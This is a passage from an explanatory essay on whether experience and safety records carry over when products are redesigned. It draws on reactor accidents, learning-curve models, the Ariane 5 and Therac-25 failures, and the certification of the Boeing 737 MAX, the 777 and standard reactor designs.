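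A shutdown usually means that the safety system worked, and a cautious operator who sets narrow limits will have more shutdowns. Frequent shutdowns show that a plant is not yet running smoothly, but they don't measure how much closer it is to a serious accident.

Two of the most famous reactor accidents happened at young plants. Three Mile Island 2, in Pennsylvania, had been in commercial operation for three months when its core partly melted in March 1979. Chernobyl 4, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded in April 1986, less than two and a half years after it first supplied electricity. Construction was booming in both periods, and perhaps a fifth of the world's reactors were that young. If age made no difference, the chance of both accidents happening at such young reactors would be about 4%.

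That calculation makes the pattern look stronger than it is, because the cutoff of two and a half years was taken from the accidents. A one-year cutoff, chosen in advance, would have included only one of them. The three reactors that melted down at Fukushima in 2011 were between 35 and 40 years old, although the immediate cause was a tsunami.

Three Mile Island 2 and Chernobyl 4 were young reactors when their accidents happened, but their designs were not new. Babcock & Wilcox had built several reactors like Three Mile Island 2, including the one next door, which had been running since 1974. The same kind of relief valve that stuck open at Three Mile Island had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977. Chernobyl 4 was the fourth reactor of its type at the site, and the first of that type anywhere had started up near Leningrad in 1973. The older units shared its dangerous features,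 including control rods that could briefly increase power as they entered the core.

The two accidents are therefore weak evidence that new reactor designs are dangerous at first. They fit better with the idea that a new plant's staff lack practice, though even that is uncertain. The Chernobyl plant's newness played a part, because the experiment under way was left over from bringing the plant into service. It tested whether a slowing turbine could briefly power the pumps, and earlier attempts had failed. But the staff had also disabled safety systems and were running the reactor in a state that would have been dangerous in a plant of any age.

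### Whose inexperience?

Designers, crews and maintenance workers can all lack experience with a new product, and each group's inexperience should leave a different pattern in the accident data:

| Who lacks experience | Where accidents should be concentrated | What should reduce them |
|---|---|---|
| Designers | Every copy of the design, whoever operates it | A fix to the whole fleet |
| Crews | Operators new to the design, even if it is an old one | Each crew's hours on the type |
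| Maintenance workers | Equipment failures at workshops new to the design | Each workshop's practice |

Accident rates by years since introduction mix the effects of design flaws, inexperienced pilots and inexperienced mechanics, because everyone is new to a design when it first enters service. Late adopters are the most informative cases. If an airline buys its first airplane of a certain model ten years after the model came out, the manufacturer has probably fixed the worst design flaws, but the airline's pilots and mechanics are still new to it. If late adopters have as many accidents at first as the original customers did, inexperience is the main problem, but if they have few, the problem was mostly in the design.

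The published aviation figures can't be used for this test because they group accidents by airplane type, not by how long each airline has used it. That difference matters in cases like the Bangalore crash, which happened when the A320 had been flying passengers for almost two years but Indian Airlines had been flying it for less than one.

The official findings of cause in Boeing's 2001 summary don't separate new airplane types from old ones. Investigators blamed the flight crew for 66% of the 1990s hull losses whose cause they had determined, the airplane for 13% and maintenance for 5%. Weener adds that the crew is the last link in the chain of events, so investigators tend to name it as the primary cause when it fails to prevent an accident that others helped cause. For example, they could attribute the Strasbourg crash to crew error or to a display that made the error more likely. Over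 the jet age's first three decades, the share of accidents blamed on crews stayed between 70% and 77%, even as airplanes changed greatly. If crews' inexperience with new types were a major cause, one might expect that share to rise when airlines introduced many new types, but a count that assigns each accident a single cause may be too crude to show it.

The fighter data can't answer the question either. Kamins measured how much technical experience carried over within a company, which suggests that the designers' knowledge made the difference. But a fighter that closely resembles its predecessor is also easier to fly and repair, and the Air Force often moved the same pilots and mechanics from one to the other.

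## Why do some lessons survive a redesign while others lapse or mislead?

A carry-over share, such as the 0.7 that Benkard estimated for the L-1011, is an average over many lessons. After a redesign, some lessons are as useful as before, some are useless, and a few do harm because people keep applying them where they no longer hold. The average is good enough for forecasting labor hours, but a single false belief can cause an accident.

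### Knowing the parts and knowing how they fit together

Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, distinguish two kinds of knowledge that a firm needs to design a product. Component knowledge concerns the individual parts, such as the motor and the blades of a fan. Architectural knowledge concerns how the parts work together, such as how the size of the motor and the shape of the blades affect the flow of air. A redesign can change either, both or neither:

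| | Parts work together as before | Parts work together differently |
|---|---|---|
| **Same basic parts** | Incremental: a ceiling fan gets a stronger motor | Architectural: a maker of ceiling fans designs a portable one |
| **New kinds of parts** | Modular: a telephone gets a digital dial instead of an analog one | Radical: the fan maker switches to central air conditioning |

Tushman and Anderson drew a simpler distinction in 1986 between changes that build on a firm's existing skills (competence-enhancing) and changes that destroy the value of those skills (competence-destroying). Incremental changes are the first kind, and radical changes are the second. Henderson and Clark argue that an architectural change does both. After such a change, a fan maker still knows how to make motors and blades, but some of what it knows about combining them is wrong.

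Henderson and Clark (1990) argue that a change in how a product's components fit together can be harder for a firm to deal with than a radical change. A maker of ceiling fans that moves into air conditioning can see that it has to learn about refrigerants. If it moves into portable fans, it may think it already knows the product.

Firms also tend to stop noticing their architectural knowledge, which is what they know about how a product's parts work together. Once an industry has settled on a basic design, engineers stop comparing alternatives and work on improving the parts. Their knowledge of the connections between parts ends up in routines, such as who meets whom every week, which measurements people ignore, and which fix they try first. These routines save time, but people can follow them without remembering the reasons for them.

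In the 1970s, engineers at one carmaker used their traditional methods to design a hood from a new, lighter steel. In tests, the hood shook with the engine's vibrations. The methods had always worked with ordinary steel, but nobody quite knew why, so nobody could predict that they would fail with the new one.

### How the makers of chip equipment lost their lead

Henderson and Clark tested their idea on photolithographic aligners, the machines that position a photomask over a wafer and shine light through it to print the circuit pattern. They collected data on every aligner development project from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed more than 100 people. The industry went through four architectural changes in that period, and a new firm took the lead with each one. The old leaders usually invested heavily in the new kind of machine, with little success.

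By 1973, Kasper Instruments supplied about half the market for contact aligners, which press the mask against the wafer. Contact can damage the mask or contaminate the wafer, so Kasper introduced a machine that could also hold the mask a small distance away. Nearly half the aligners it sold from 1974 on had this "proximity" option, but customers rarely used it. Sales fell steadily, and Kasper left the industry in 1981.

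The weak point was the mechanism that sets the gap between mask and wafer. In a contact aligner, it only separates the two while the operator lines them up, so its precision hardly matters. In a proximity aligner, it has to hold the mask parallel to the wafer and at exactly the right height during the exposure. Its accuracy depends partly on how it connects to the rest of the machine. Kasper thought of the new aligner as a modified contact aligner and changed the mechanism only slightly.

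When customers complained about accuracy, Kasper mostly blamed their wafer processing, because processing errors had been the main source of trouble with contact aligners. Then Canon released a proximity aligner with a much better gap mechanism. Kasper's engineers judged it by the criteria they used for their own machines and concluded that it was merely a copy of Kasper's. GCA, a later market leader, said the same about the Nikon machine that displaced its own.

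Kasper had other problems, including several rapid changes of top management and trouble with high-volume manufacturing. Henderson and Clark also relied heavily on interviews with people who already knew which firms had won, and hindsight makes it easy to find a connection that the losers missed. But a lack of money or talent alone doesn't easily explain why two leading firms dismissed a better machine as a copy.

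### A model of how much skill survives

*Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology* (Jovanovic and Nyarko, 1996) models mathematically how the skill lost in switching technologies depends on the size of the change. In the model, a producer has to find the right setting for a technology, such as the temperature of a furnace, and can learn it only by using the technology. The right settings for the old and new technologies are related, so knowing the old one gives the producer partial information about the new one.

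Karp and Lee (2000), in *Learning-by-Doing and the Choice of Technology*, restate the model in a form that is easy to work with. Output in each period is

output = γⁿ × [1 − (ideal setting − chosen setting)²]

Here n is the grade of the technology, and γ, which is greater than 1, is how much better each grade can be than the one before. The ideal setting varies randomly around a fixed target, so the producer does best to choose its best guess of the target. On average, this gives

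expected output = γⁿ × (1 − V − noise)

V measures the producer's uncertainty about the target (its variance), and is small for an expert. The noise is the variance of the random variation, which no amount of practice can remove. Each period of use reduces the uncertainty:

1/V next period = 1/V now + 1/noise

When the producer moves up a grade, the target changes:

new target = √α × old target + random shift

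The uncertainty therefore changes as well:

V after the switch = α × V before the switch + novelty

Novelty is the variance of the random shift. A small step has little novelty and an α close to 1. As steps get larger, novelty rises and α falls, so the producer's old skill becomes less useful.

Suppose the noise is 0.1 and a new technology can be 20% better than the old one. If it is a small step away, α is 0.9 and the novelty is 0.05. If it is a large step away, α is 0.5 and the novelty is 0.25, which is about as much change as six or seven small steps in a row. The table gives expected output in the first period, where 100 is perfect performance with the old technology:

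| Producer | V with the old technology | Keeps the old technology | Takes the small step | Takes the large step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.02 | 88 | 100 | 77 |
| Beginner | 0.40 | 50 | 59 | 54 |

Both producers gain from the small step, and the expert gains more because most of its skill carries over. With the large step, the expert loses 11 points, but the beginner still gains because it has little skill to lose.

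An expert who looks only at the current period will therefore refuse the large step, while the beginner takes it. One period later, the beginner has some practice and produces 98, while the expert still produces 88. Jovanovic and Nyarko call this overtaking and suggest that a skilled producer may stop growing while a less skilled one keeps switching to better technologies.

Whether the expert is being rational depends on how much it values the future. If it took the large step, it would lose 11 points in the first period but gain 11 in the second and more after that. Karp and Lee prove that firms that are patient enough are never overtaken in this way. Delay makes more sense for a firm that badly needs this year's income. It can also make sense if rivals would learn just as much from the firm's experience, since the firm would then take the initial loss without gaining an advantage.

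The model also assumes that the producer knows how large the step is, but Kasper did not know this. A producer should give each new result a weight of V/(V + noise) when it updates its guess. After the large step, the expert's V is 0.26, so the first result should get a weight of 72%. If the expert thinks nothing has changed, it will use its old V of 0.02 and give that result a weight of only 17%. It will mostly keep trusting the old setting, much as Kasper did when it blamed its customers. This is negative transfer, and the expert is more prone to it than the beginner because the expert is more confident.

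### Ariane 5 flight 501

The first flight of Ariane 5, a European rocket, ended after about 40 seconds on June 4, 1996. The Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) attributes the failure to software that had worked well on the older Ariane 4.

Two identical units, one active and one backup, measured the rocket's motion. Part of their software aligned them before launch. On Ariane 4, this part kept running for about 40 seconds after liftoff so that, if the countdown stopped in its last few seconds, the launch team could restart it without realigning the units, which took at least 45 minutes. The feature had proved useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need it, but the developers kept it for commonality with Ariane 4. The board presumed that they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

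The alignment program converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format that cannot hold values above 32,767. Engineers had found seven variables that might cause an error in such conversions. They protected four and left three unprotected, including this one, partly to limit the computer's workload. They reasoned that the three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

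That was true on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast, and about 30 seconds after liftoff the number became too large.

The specification required a unit to shut down after any such error. That rule made sense for random hardware faults, because a healthy backup could take over. Here, both units ran the same software on nearly the same data, so both failed, the backup first and the active unit about 0.05 seconds later. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swiveled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had never happened, and the rocket broke up.

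Tests on the ground could have revealed the problem. But the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the requirements for the units, so nobody tested them under those conditions. In simulations of the whole flight, engineers used software models in place of the real units. The board accepted that the engineers had valid technical reasons for this, but thought it risky to assume that use on Ariane 4 had proved the equipment fit for Ariane 5. After the accident, engineers ran the real software with the real trajectory and reproduced the failure.

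The number stayed small because of Ariane 4's trajectory, but the developers treated its size as a property of the software. The shutdown rule likewise rested on experience with hardware faults, and the units shut down exactly as it specified.

*An analysis of the Ariane 5 flight 501 failure* (1997) treats the accident as a systems engineering problem and disputes that poor software engineering was the real cause. Much of the inquiry board's evidence supports that reading, since the software would probably have kept working on Ariane 4. The European Space Agency decided to act on all the board's recommendations, according to its *Ariane 501* (1996). One was to identify every unstated assumption in the flight software about the values it would receive.

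### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, and some of them died. The fullest account is *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), which draws on lawsuits and the files of US and Canadian regulators.

Before the Therac-25, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) had built the Therac-6 and Therac-20 with a French company. Both were older machines with a computer added for convenience, and they kept the original hardware interlocks, which physically prevented unsafe operation. AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer. The company reused parts of the old software but left out some of the hardware safeguards, relying on software for much of the protection.

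The machine could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. The X-ray mode used a much more intense electron beam, which the machine converted into X-rays before it reached the patient. The wrong combination of settings could therefore be extremely dangerous.

AECL excluded programming errors from its 1983 safety analysis of the machine on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justifying the figure.

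The first known overdose happened in Marietta, Georgia, in June 1985. A physicist at the clinic asked AECL whether the machine could produce an electron beam without spreading it out, and the company's engineers said it couldn't. After a second overdose, in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL blamed a faulty switch, modified its machines and told customers that the machines were now safer. Leveson and Turner report that one of the modified machines overdosed a woman in Yakima, Washington, that December. AECL told the clinic in a letter that an overdose was impossible and no other incidents had occurred.

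In March 1986, the machine in Tyler, Texas, overdosed a patient. AECL again said this was impossible and suggested the hospital might have an electrical problem. The hospital found none and on April 7 put the machine back into service, where it overdosed another patient four days later.

No one found a fault in the software until then. In lecture slides on the case, Feitelson attributes the accidents to race conditions in reading the operator's input, meaning the result depended on the exact timing of tasks that shared data. A sixth overdose followed in Yakima in January 1987. AECL recalled the machines that year for extensive changes, including hardware protection against software errors.

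The Therac-20 already contained the software error behind the Tyler overdoses, but its interlocks kept the error from hurting anyone. The machine's good record was therefore little evidence that the software was safe without them. Leveson and Turner write that safety is a quality of the system that uses the software, and that reusing a program doesn't make the new system safe.

AECL also seems to have kept looking for the kinds of faults it knew from older machines. Its safety analysis covered only hardware failures, and the company first attributed the accidents to a switch and an electrical problem.

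Reuse was only one of the problems. One person wrote the software over several years with very little documentation, and AECL seems to have done little separate testing of the software. Completely new software written the same way might have been just as dangerous. Leveson, in *Medical Devices*, also notes that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so information about how AECL developed and tested the software is incomplete.

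The same mistake is still possible. Thirty years later, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that where manufacturers still use hardware backups, software often controls them.

### Does change itself teach?

Change may threaten the value of experience, but Mishina argues that it can also be the main source of learning, based on Boeing's production of B-17 bombers at Plant No. 2 in Seattle.

An ordinary learning curve counts every airplane equally. Mishina instead measured experience by the plant's highest monthly output so far, which rises only when the plant builds more in a month than it ever has. Each doubling of that record was associated with about 30% fewer labor hours per airframe, after adjusting for the current rate of output and capital per worker. Once the record was in the equation, the total number of airplanes built added almost no explanatory power.

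Boeing had equipped the plant to build 75 airplanes a month, but it built 362 in March 1944 with little further investment. Greater worker skill can't explain the higher output, because many of the original craftsmen had joined the military or become supervisors, and most of their replacements had only a year or two of factory experience.

Mishina thinks the managers did most of the learning. As the plant ran out of floor space, they had to move airplanes through it faster. They divided the work into smaller sections, cut stocks of parts and reduced the time workers spent waiting or correcting badly fitting pieces. The average time an airplane spent in production fell from 1.48 months in late 1942 to 0.48 months in 1944. In Henderson and Clark's terms, these lessons were a kind of architectural knowledge, about how the parts of a factory fit together.

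The changes in the study were mostly to the pace of production and not to the airplane, so it doesn't show that redesigns lead to learning. Its findings also depend heavily on the last nine months of data, when output was below its peak, because record output and total output had risen together until then and their effects are hard to separate. Labor hours rose late in those nine months, as Mishina's theory predicts, but the plant was also preparing to build the B-29, and the disruption could have hidden some learning.

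Hours per airplane also kept falling for five months after the March record, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only new records produce learning. The economist Ross Thomson, commenting on Mishina's study, adds that learning may instead produce the records, since a plant that has learned to work better can build more airplanes and use fewer hours on each. Thomson also notes that firms can learn while their rate of output stays constant.

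Both theories predict that a firm that never changes the task will eventually stop improving. In Mishina's model, costs level off once a plant stops setting new records. Jovanovic and Nyarko (1995), in *A Bayesian Learning Model Fitted to a Variety of Empirical Learning Curves*, likewise argue that any single process probably has a limit to how productive it can become. In the numerical example above, the expert can approach but never exceed an output of 90 with the old technology, while a producer that switches can approach 108.

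Such a firm may also never learn which of its rules depend on conditions that have not changed. The hood designers had no reason to ask why their methods worked until the steel changed. Making several generations side by side, as the plant in Egelman's study did, may be a cheaper way to find out than waiting for such a change.

### Which lessons to check after a redesign

Whether a lesson survives a redesign depends on how much the conditions behind it have changed, and this can be hard to see. The proximity aligner looked like a minor update, and Ariane 5's measuring units were nearly identical to Ariane 4's.

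Methods of investigation seem to survive best. The simulation that reproduced the Ariane failure used techniques that engineers could have applied before the launch, with the trajectory as the only input from the new rocket. The table also compares other kinds of lesson. Its entries are rough judgments based on a few cases, studied mainly because something had gone wrong.

| Kind of lesson | Example | After a small change | After a large change |
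|---|---|---|---|
| Component facts | How to build an accurate lens | Still true | Still true if the part works on the same principle, otherwise useless |
| Interactions | The gap mechanism hardly affects the image | Usually true, but one changed connection can make it false | Often false, and harmful if people think the change is small |
| Procedures | Shut down a faulty unit and switch to the backup | Usually safe | Safe only if the original reasons for it still apply |
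| Investigation methods | Run the real software through a simulated flight | Work as before | Still work, but need data from the new design |
| Habits | Blame the usual cause first, and leave working software alone | Save time | Can hide new problems, and are hard to notice because nobody wrote them down |

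## When can an old design's safety record count for a new one?

Regulators usually have to approve a new airplane or reactor before anyone has used it. Tests catch many faults, but they can't directly show that accidents will be as rare as modern standards require. Regulators therefore rely partly on the record of earlier designs and judge how much of it still applies. An airliner's record is often good evidence about the next model's safety, but this wasn't true of the Therac-20 and its successor, the Therac-25.

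### How many failure-free hours does a safety claim need?

According to Cosgrove (1994), in *Innovation, Engineering Practice, and Product Liability in Commercial Aviation*, an airliner manufacturer's analysis must show that the chance of a failure that destroys the airplane is one in a billion or less. Regulators apply this limit to each hour of flight.

Suppose a system fails at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. It has a chance of e^(−λt) of running for t hours without failing. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, we need enough failure-free hours that a system failing at rate λ would have only a 5% chance of lasting that long:

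t ≈ 3/λ

The last column assumes a fleet of 1,000 airplanes that each fly 3,500 hours a year.

| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free hours needed | Time the fleet needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 1 month |
| 1 per 10 million hours | 30 million | 9 years |
| 1 per billion hours | 3 billion | 860 years |

A single failure along the way would raise the last total from 3 billion hours to 4.7 billion.

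Testing before service can't confirm extremely low failure rates. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for one copy to fail, or 114 years for the first failure among 10,000 copies running at once.

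A standard of one failure per billion hours isn't excessive, though. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with that failure rate would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. That is the chance for one critical system, and an airliner has many.

Counting flights gives a similar result. The newest generation of jets has had about 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights. A new model would need 75 million flights without a fatal accident to show that it is at least that safe.

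Strictly speaking, any redesign restarts the safety record, because the earlier hours of use belong to a different product. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, comes close to this position. It accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions, according to *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021).

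### Partial credit for the old record

Salako and colleagues think it is reasonable to object that this is too strict, since small changes rarely make a system much less reliable. But it is hard to work out how much credit to give the old design's record. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) studies safety systems that act only on demand, such as one that shuts down an overheating reactor.

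Suppose we know that the old system fails on one demand in 1,000, and we are 90% confident that its replacement is no worse. That leaves a 10% chance that the new system is worse, and in the worst case it would then fail on every demand. Its expected chance of failure could therefore be about 10%, a hundred times the old system's.

A few successful tests greatly reduce that worst-case figure. With slightly weaker beliefs about the old system, it starts at 11%, then falls to 0.5% after ten successful tests and to 0.104% after 1,000. More tests can't bring it below 0.1%. In this version of the model, the old record helps to show that the new system is about as good as the old one, but not that it is better.

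Starting from the old system's record can also be a mistake even when the replacement is certainly no worse. Suppose the old system was equally likely to be good, failing once in 10,000 demands, or terrible, failing once in ten. Engineers then improve it so that, if it was terrible, it now fails only once in 1,000 demands. The new system passes 1,000 tests. Someone who reused the old beliefs would conclude that it is almost certainly good, because a terrible system would have failed. But a system that fails once in 1,000 demands has a 37% chance of passing all the tests. The correct estimate of the failure probability is 3.6 times the estimate based on the old beliefs.

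### Downer's explanation of airliner safety

Airliners nonetheless turn out to be about as reliable as regulators predict. Downer tries to explain how this is possible in *The Aviation Paradox* (2017) and the later book *Rational Accidents*.

Engineers test individual parts and then calculate the reliability of the whole. If each of two engines has a one-in-10,000 chance of failing on a flight, the chance that both fail is one in 100 million. But this assumes that the failures are independent, and a flock of birds can disable both engines at once. No set of tests covers every such possibility, and even a small oversight matters when the target is one failure in a billion hours.

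Downer argues that regulators' predictions succeed because they rest on the service record of earlier airliners. Millions of flights reveal faults that tests missed, investigators trace the causes, and manufacturers correct them. These lessons often concern specific details, so they remain useful only if the next design is similar. Manufacturers therefore change airliners slowly. They adopted fly-by-wire controls and composite materials only after military aircraft had used them for decades.

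Nuclear reactors have neither a long safety record nor a stable design. The world had only about 400 in 2011, spread across several types, and builders adapt even reactors of the same type to local conditions. Westinghouse put the chance of core damage in its AP1000 at about one in two million per year of operation. Confirming that with 95% confidence would take about six million reactor-years without core damage, but all the world's reactors together have run for roughly 20,000. Downer cites estimates that serious meltdowns have happened about once every 1,300 to 3,600 reactor-years, far more often than official assessments predicted.

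After Chernobyl and Fukushima, many nuclear experts said the accidents had little bearing on reactors of other designs. Downer replies that, by the same logic, accident-free years at reactors of one design are little evidence that another design is safe.

### Objections to Downer

Airliners may have changed more than this account allows. Downer acknowledges research in which many aviation engineers described the switch to composites as radical, but takes this as a sign of how conservative the industry is. That reply is not very convincing, because by that reasoning almost any successful change could count as small. A fair test would rate the size of each change before anyone knew how it turned out.

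Concorde, Downer's main example of a radical airliner, is also weak evidence, because it made too few flights for its one crash to give a reliable estimate of its accident rate.

Reactor operators can also learn from events much more common than meltdowns, such as unplanned shutdowns and stuck valves. Different designs also share many kinds of parts. Downer agrees that some lessons carry over, but thinks they are fewer and less useful than in aviation. He seems right about rare interactions between parts, but less so about the parts themselves.

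Finally, a reactor can be fairly safe even if nobody can establish how often its core will melt. The containment building at Three Mile Island kept in most of the radioactive material. This objection is compatible with Downer's practical advice to pay more attention to the consequences of accidents, and so to evacuation plans and the practice of building several reactors on one site.

### When a changed aircraft must meet current standards

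If similarity to an older design is evidence of safety, regulators need a way to judge how similar two designs are. Downer writes in *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that they can never perfectly define a "light modification". Aviation law still has to set a limit on what counts as one.

A manufacturer that changes an approved airplane usually asks the regulator to amend its type certificate, the document that approves the design. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and its European counterpart follow nearly the same steps:

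1. If the change is so extensive that the regulator would have to recheck almost the whole design, the manufacturer needs a new certificate.
2. Otherwise, the changed airplane must normally meet the standards in force on the date of the application.
3. The manufacturer can keep older standards if the change is not significant. It can also keep them for areas that the change doesn't affect, or where the new standards would add little safety or be impractical.
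4. If the airplane has an unusual feature that the standards don't adequately cover, the regulator writes special conditions for it.

A change is significant if it alters the airplane's general configuration or the principles of its construction, or if it invalidates the assumptions behind the original approval.

The part about assumptions addresses the problem that destroyed Ariane 5, but it works only if someone knows what the assumptions were. Manufacturers also have a strong incentive to find that little has changed, because an amended certificate can save them years of redesign, and pilots who can already fly the old model may need very little training for the new one.

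### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the first 737 in 1967 and approved the 737 MAX in March 2017 as an amendment to the same certificate. Boeing kept the basic airframe, much of the cockpit and many of the pilots' procedures. The FAA also let Boeing keep an older cockpit warning system, accepting that full compliance with current standards would be impractical.

The main change was a pair of larger, more efficient engines. According to a University of Michigan account, Boeing had to mount them farther forward because the 737 sits low to the ground, and the airplane tended to pitch up in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down.

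The original version of MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, worked only in unusual high-speed maneuvers and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. During flight tests, Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The new version could also act repeatedly, and it relied on a single sensor at a time, although the airplane had two.

Boeing's safety case depended on several assumptions, some of which came from earlier 737s:

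| Assumption | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Pilots would recognize a false activation as a familiar stabilizer fault and react within about four seconds. | The bad sensor also set off other warnings, which made the problem hard to recognize. One Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator. |
| One sensor was enough, because a false activation in normal flight would not be catastrophic. | One bad sensor triggered MCAS again and again. |
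| Pilots with experience on the previous 737 needed only a short computer course. | The course and the flight manual didn't explain MCAS. Pulling back on the control column stopped automatic nose-down trim on older 737s, but didn't stop MCAS. |

Pulling back on the column had a different effect than it did in older 737s, so a pilot's experience with those planes could lead to negative transfer, in which the pilot makes a learned response that no longer works.

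On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air MAX crashed 12 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing 189 people. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. *The Boeing 737 MAX Accidents* (Daniels, 2020) reports that both airplanes were less than four months old. In both cases, a sensor gave a false reading and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

The crew who had flown the Lion Air airplane the night before had the same problem. With the help of an extra pilot in the cockpit, they cut the power to the stabilizer motor and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew also cut the power, but the airplane was flying so fast that they couldn't move the stabilizer by hand. They apparently turned the power back on, and MCAS activated again. The response Boeing expected from pilots could therefore work, but it was much less dependable than the approval had assumed.

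Communication was also partly at fault. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the expansion of MCAS, misleading the group that set the training requirements. Better rules about changed aircraft would not have solved that problem on their own.

Regulators around the world grounded the MAX in March 2019. The FAA let it fly again in November 2020 after Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors, act only once per event, and leave pilots enough control to overcome it. Pilots also had to train in a simulator.

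An international panel of regulators recommended judging each change by its effect on the whole aircraft, and in December 2020 Congress passed a law directing the FAA to move toward this approach. The law also requires manufacturers to tell the FAA more about safety-critical systems, and it barred the FAA from approving airliners without modern crew alerts after a set deadline. Congress later exempted two unfinished versions of the MAX from the deadline, on the condition that Boeing make further safety improvements across the MAX fleet.

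The 737 MAX fits Downer's theory poorly because it was a modification of one of the most widely flown airliners ever. Downer attributes the crashes to avoidable design shortcomings and suggests that Boeing's engineering culture had declined. That is plausible, but it means that a stable design isn't enough to ensure safety. The long record of earlier 737s was good evidence about the parts and procedures that still worked as before, but it provided no evidence about MCAS and made the pilots' expected response look more reliable than it was.

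### The Boeing 777

Boeing's 777 was a new design, but in 1995 the FAA let it fly routes that normally required years of service experience. Twin-engine airliners had long been required to stay within 60 minutes of an airport, at the speed they could fly on one engine. The FAA began allowing 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 in 1988, which opened up most ocean routes. An airline normally needed about a year of experience with the same airplane and engines before each step.

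The danger is that the second engine will fail before the airplane reaches an airport. For flights up to 180 minutes from an airport, the FAA's target was no more than about one engine shutdown per 50,000 engine-hours. At that rate, an eight-hour flight has about a 1-in-3,100 chance of losing one engine. The other then has about a 1-in-17,000 chance of failing during a three-hour diversion. If the failures are independent, both engines fail on about one flight in 50 million.

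Boeing wanted 180-minute approval before the 777 carried its first passengers. The FAA's special conditions replaced service experience with a test program. Boeing had to show how the design avoided problems that had affected earlier airplanes, run the engine through 3,000 simulated flights on the ground and make 1,000 flights with a test airplane. It also had to track and correct the faults that appeared.

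These tests couldn't confirm the shutdown rate statistically. Even if the 1,000 flights had lasted five hours each, they would have provided only 10,000 engine-hours. An engine with five times the target shutdown rate would have had a 37% chance of completing them without a shutdown. The approval made sense only when combined with what Boeing and the engine maker already knew. The first 777s used an enlarged version of a Pratt & Whitney engine that had years of airline service.

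The FAA gave its approval in May 1995, about a week before the first passenger flight. European regulators initially allowed only 120 minutes and required a year of experience before allowing 180.

The FAA's decision turned out well. No 777 is known to have crashed because engine failures left it too far from an airport, and in 2007 the FAA made early approval a regular option. But the tests didn't find every problem. In 1997, British Airways temporarily took its first 777s, which had an entirely new General Electric engine, off transatlantic routes because gearbox bearings were wearing out.

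A more serious flaw appeared in January 2008, after the 777 had been in service for almost 13 years. Ice in the fuel restricted the flow to both engines of a British Airways 777 approaching London. The plane landed short of the runway, and everyone survived. The investigators found that the certification requirements hadn't covered this kind of icing because nobody had recognized the risk. The calculation of one flight in 50 million depended on the engines failing independently, but here one cause affected both.

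### Approving a standard reactor design

The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, can approve a reactor design once for use at many sites. A company then cites the approved design in its license application, and the NRC generally doesn't reopen questions it has already settled. The NRC still examines the site and the operator, and inspections and tests during construction check that the plant matches the approved design.

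This process lets a safety review carry over between plants of one design, but it doesn't provide the missing years of operation. For designs that differ significantly from older reactors or use new kinds of safety features, NRC rules require evidence that each safety feature will work and that the features won't interfere with one another. The evidence can come from analysis, tests, experience or a combination. A company can instead test a prototype plant, for which the NRC may require extra safety features or a more remote site.

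The AP1000 shows how old test results can support a new design. Westinghouse developed it from the smaller AP600, which the NRC had already certified. Both designs use gravity and natural circulation instead of pumps to cool the core in an emergency. Westinghouse relied heavily on the AP600's tests, but first had to show that they still represented how water and steam would behave in the more powerful reactor. The NRC certified the AP1000 in 2006 without a full-size prototype.

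Advance approval also didn't prevent redesign. The NRC approved a revised AP1000 design in 2011, then approved well over 100 license amendments for the two AP1000 reactors at Vogtle during construction. Each amendment required another decision about whether the old analysis still held.

Some reactor safety claims are far beyond what tests can confirm. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) report in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the protection system of Britain's Sizewell B reactor was allowed no more than one failure in ten million demands, while the limit for the proposed UK EPR was one in a billion. They found no matching improvement in engineers' ability to verify such claims. British guidelines from the early 1990s were more cautious and never credited safety-critical software with better than one failure in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 successful tests can support a claim at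 that level, and separate safety systems have to provide the rest of the protection.

### Comparing the methods

Regulators often combine these methods, because each has a different weakness:

| Method | Example | When it works | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the change | Airliners that keep most of an earlier design | The old parts and procedures still work as before | A small change affects them in a way nobody checks |
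| Test the difference | The 777's engine program, the AP1000's reuse of AP600 tests | Engineers know which conditions matter | A rare condition is missing from the tests |
| Introduce gradually | Twin-engine limits of 60, 120 and then 180 minutes | Problems appear early and people respond quickly | Accidents are too rare to appear in the early stages |
| Demand fresh evidence | A prototype reactor | Failures are common enough to measure | Very low accident rates would take centuries to confirm |

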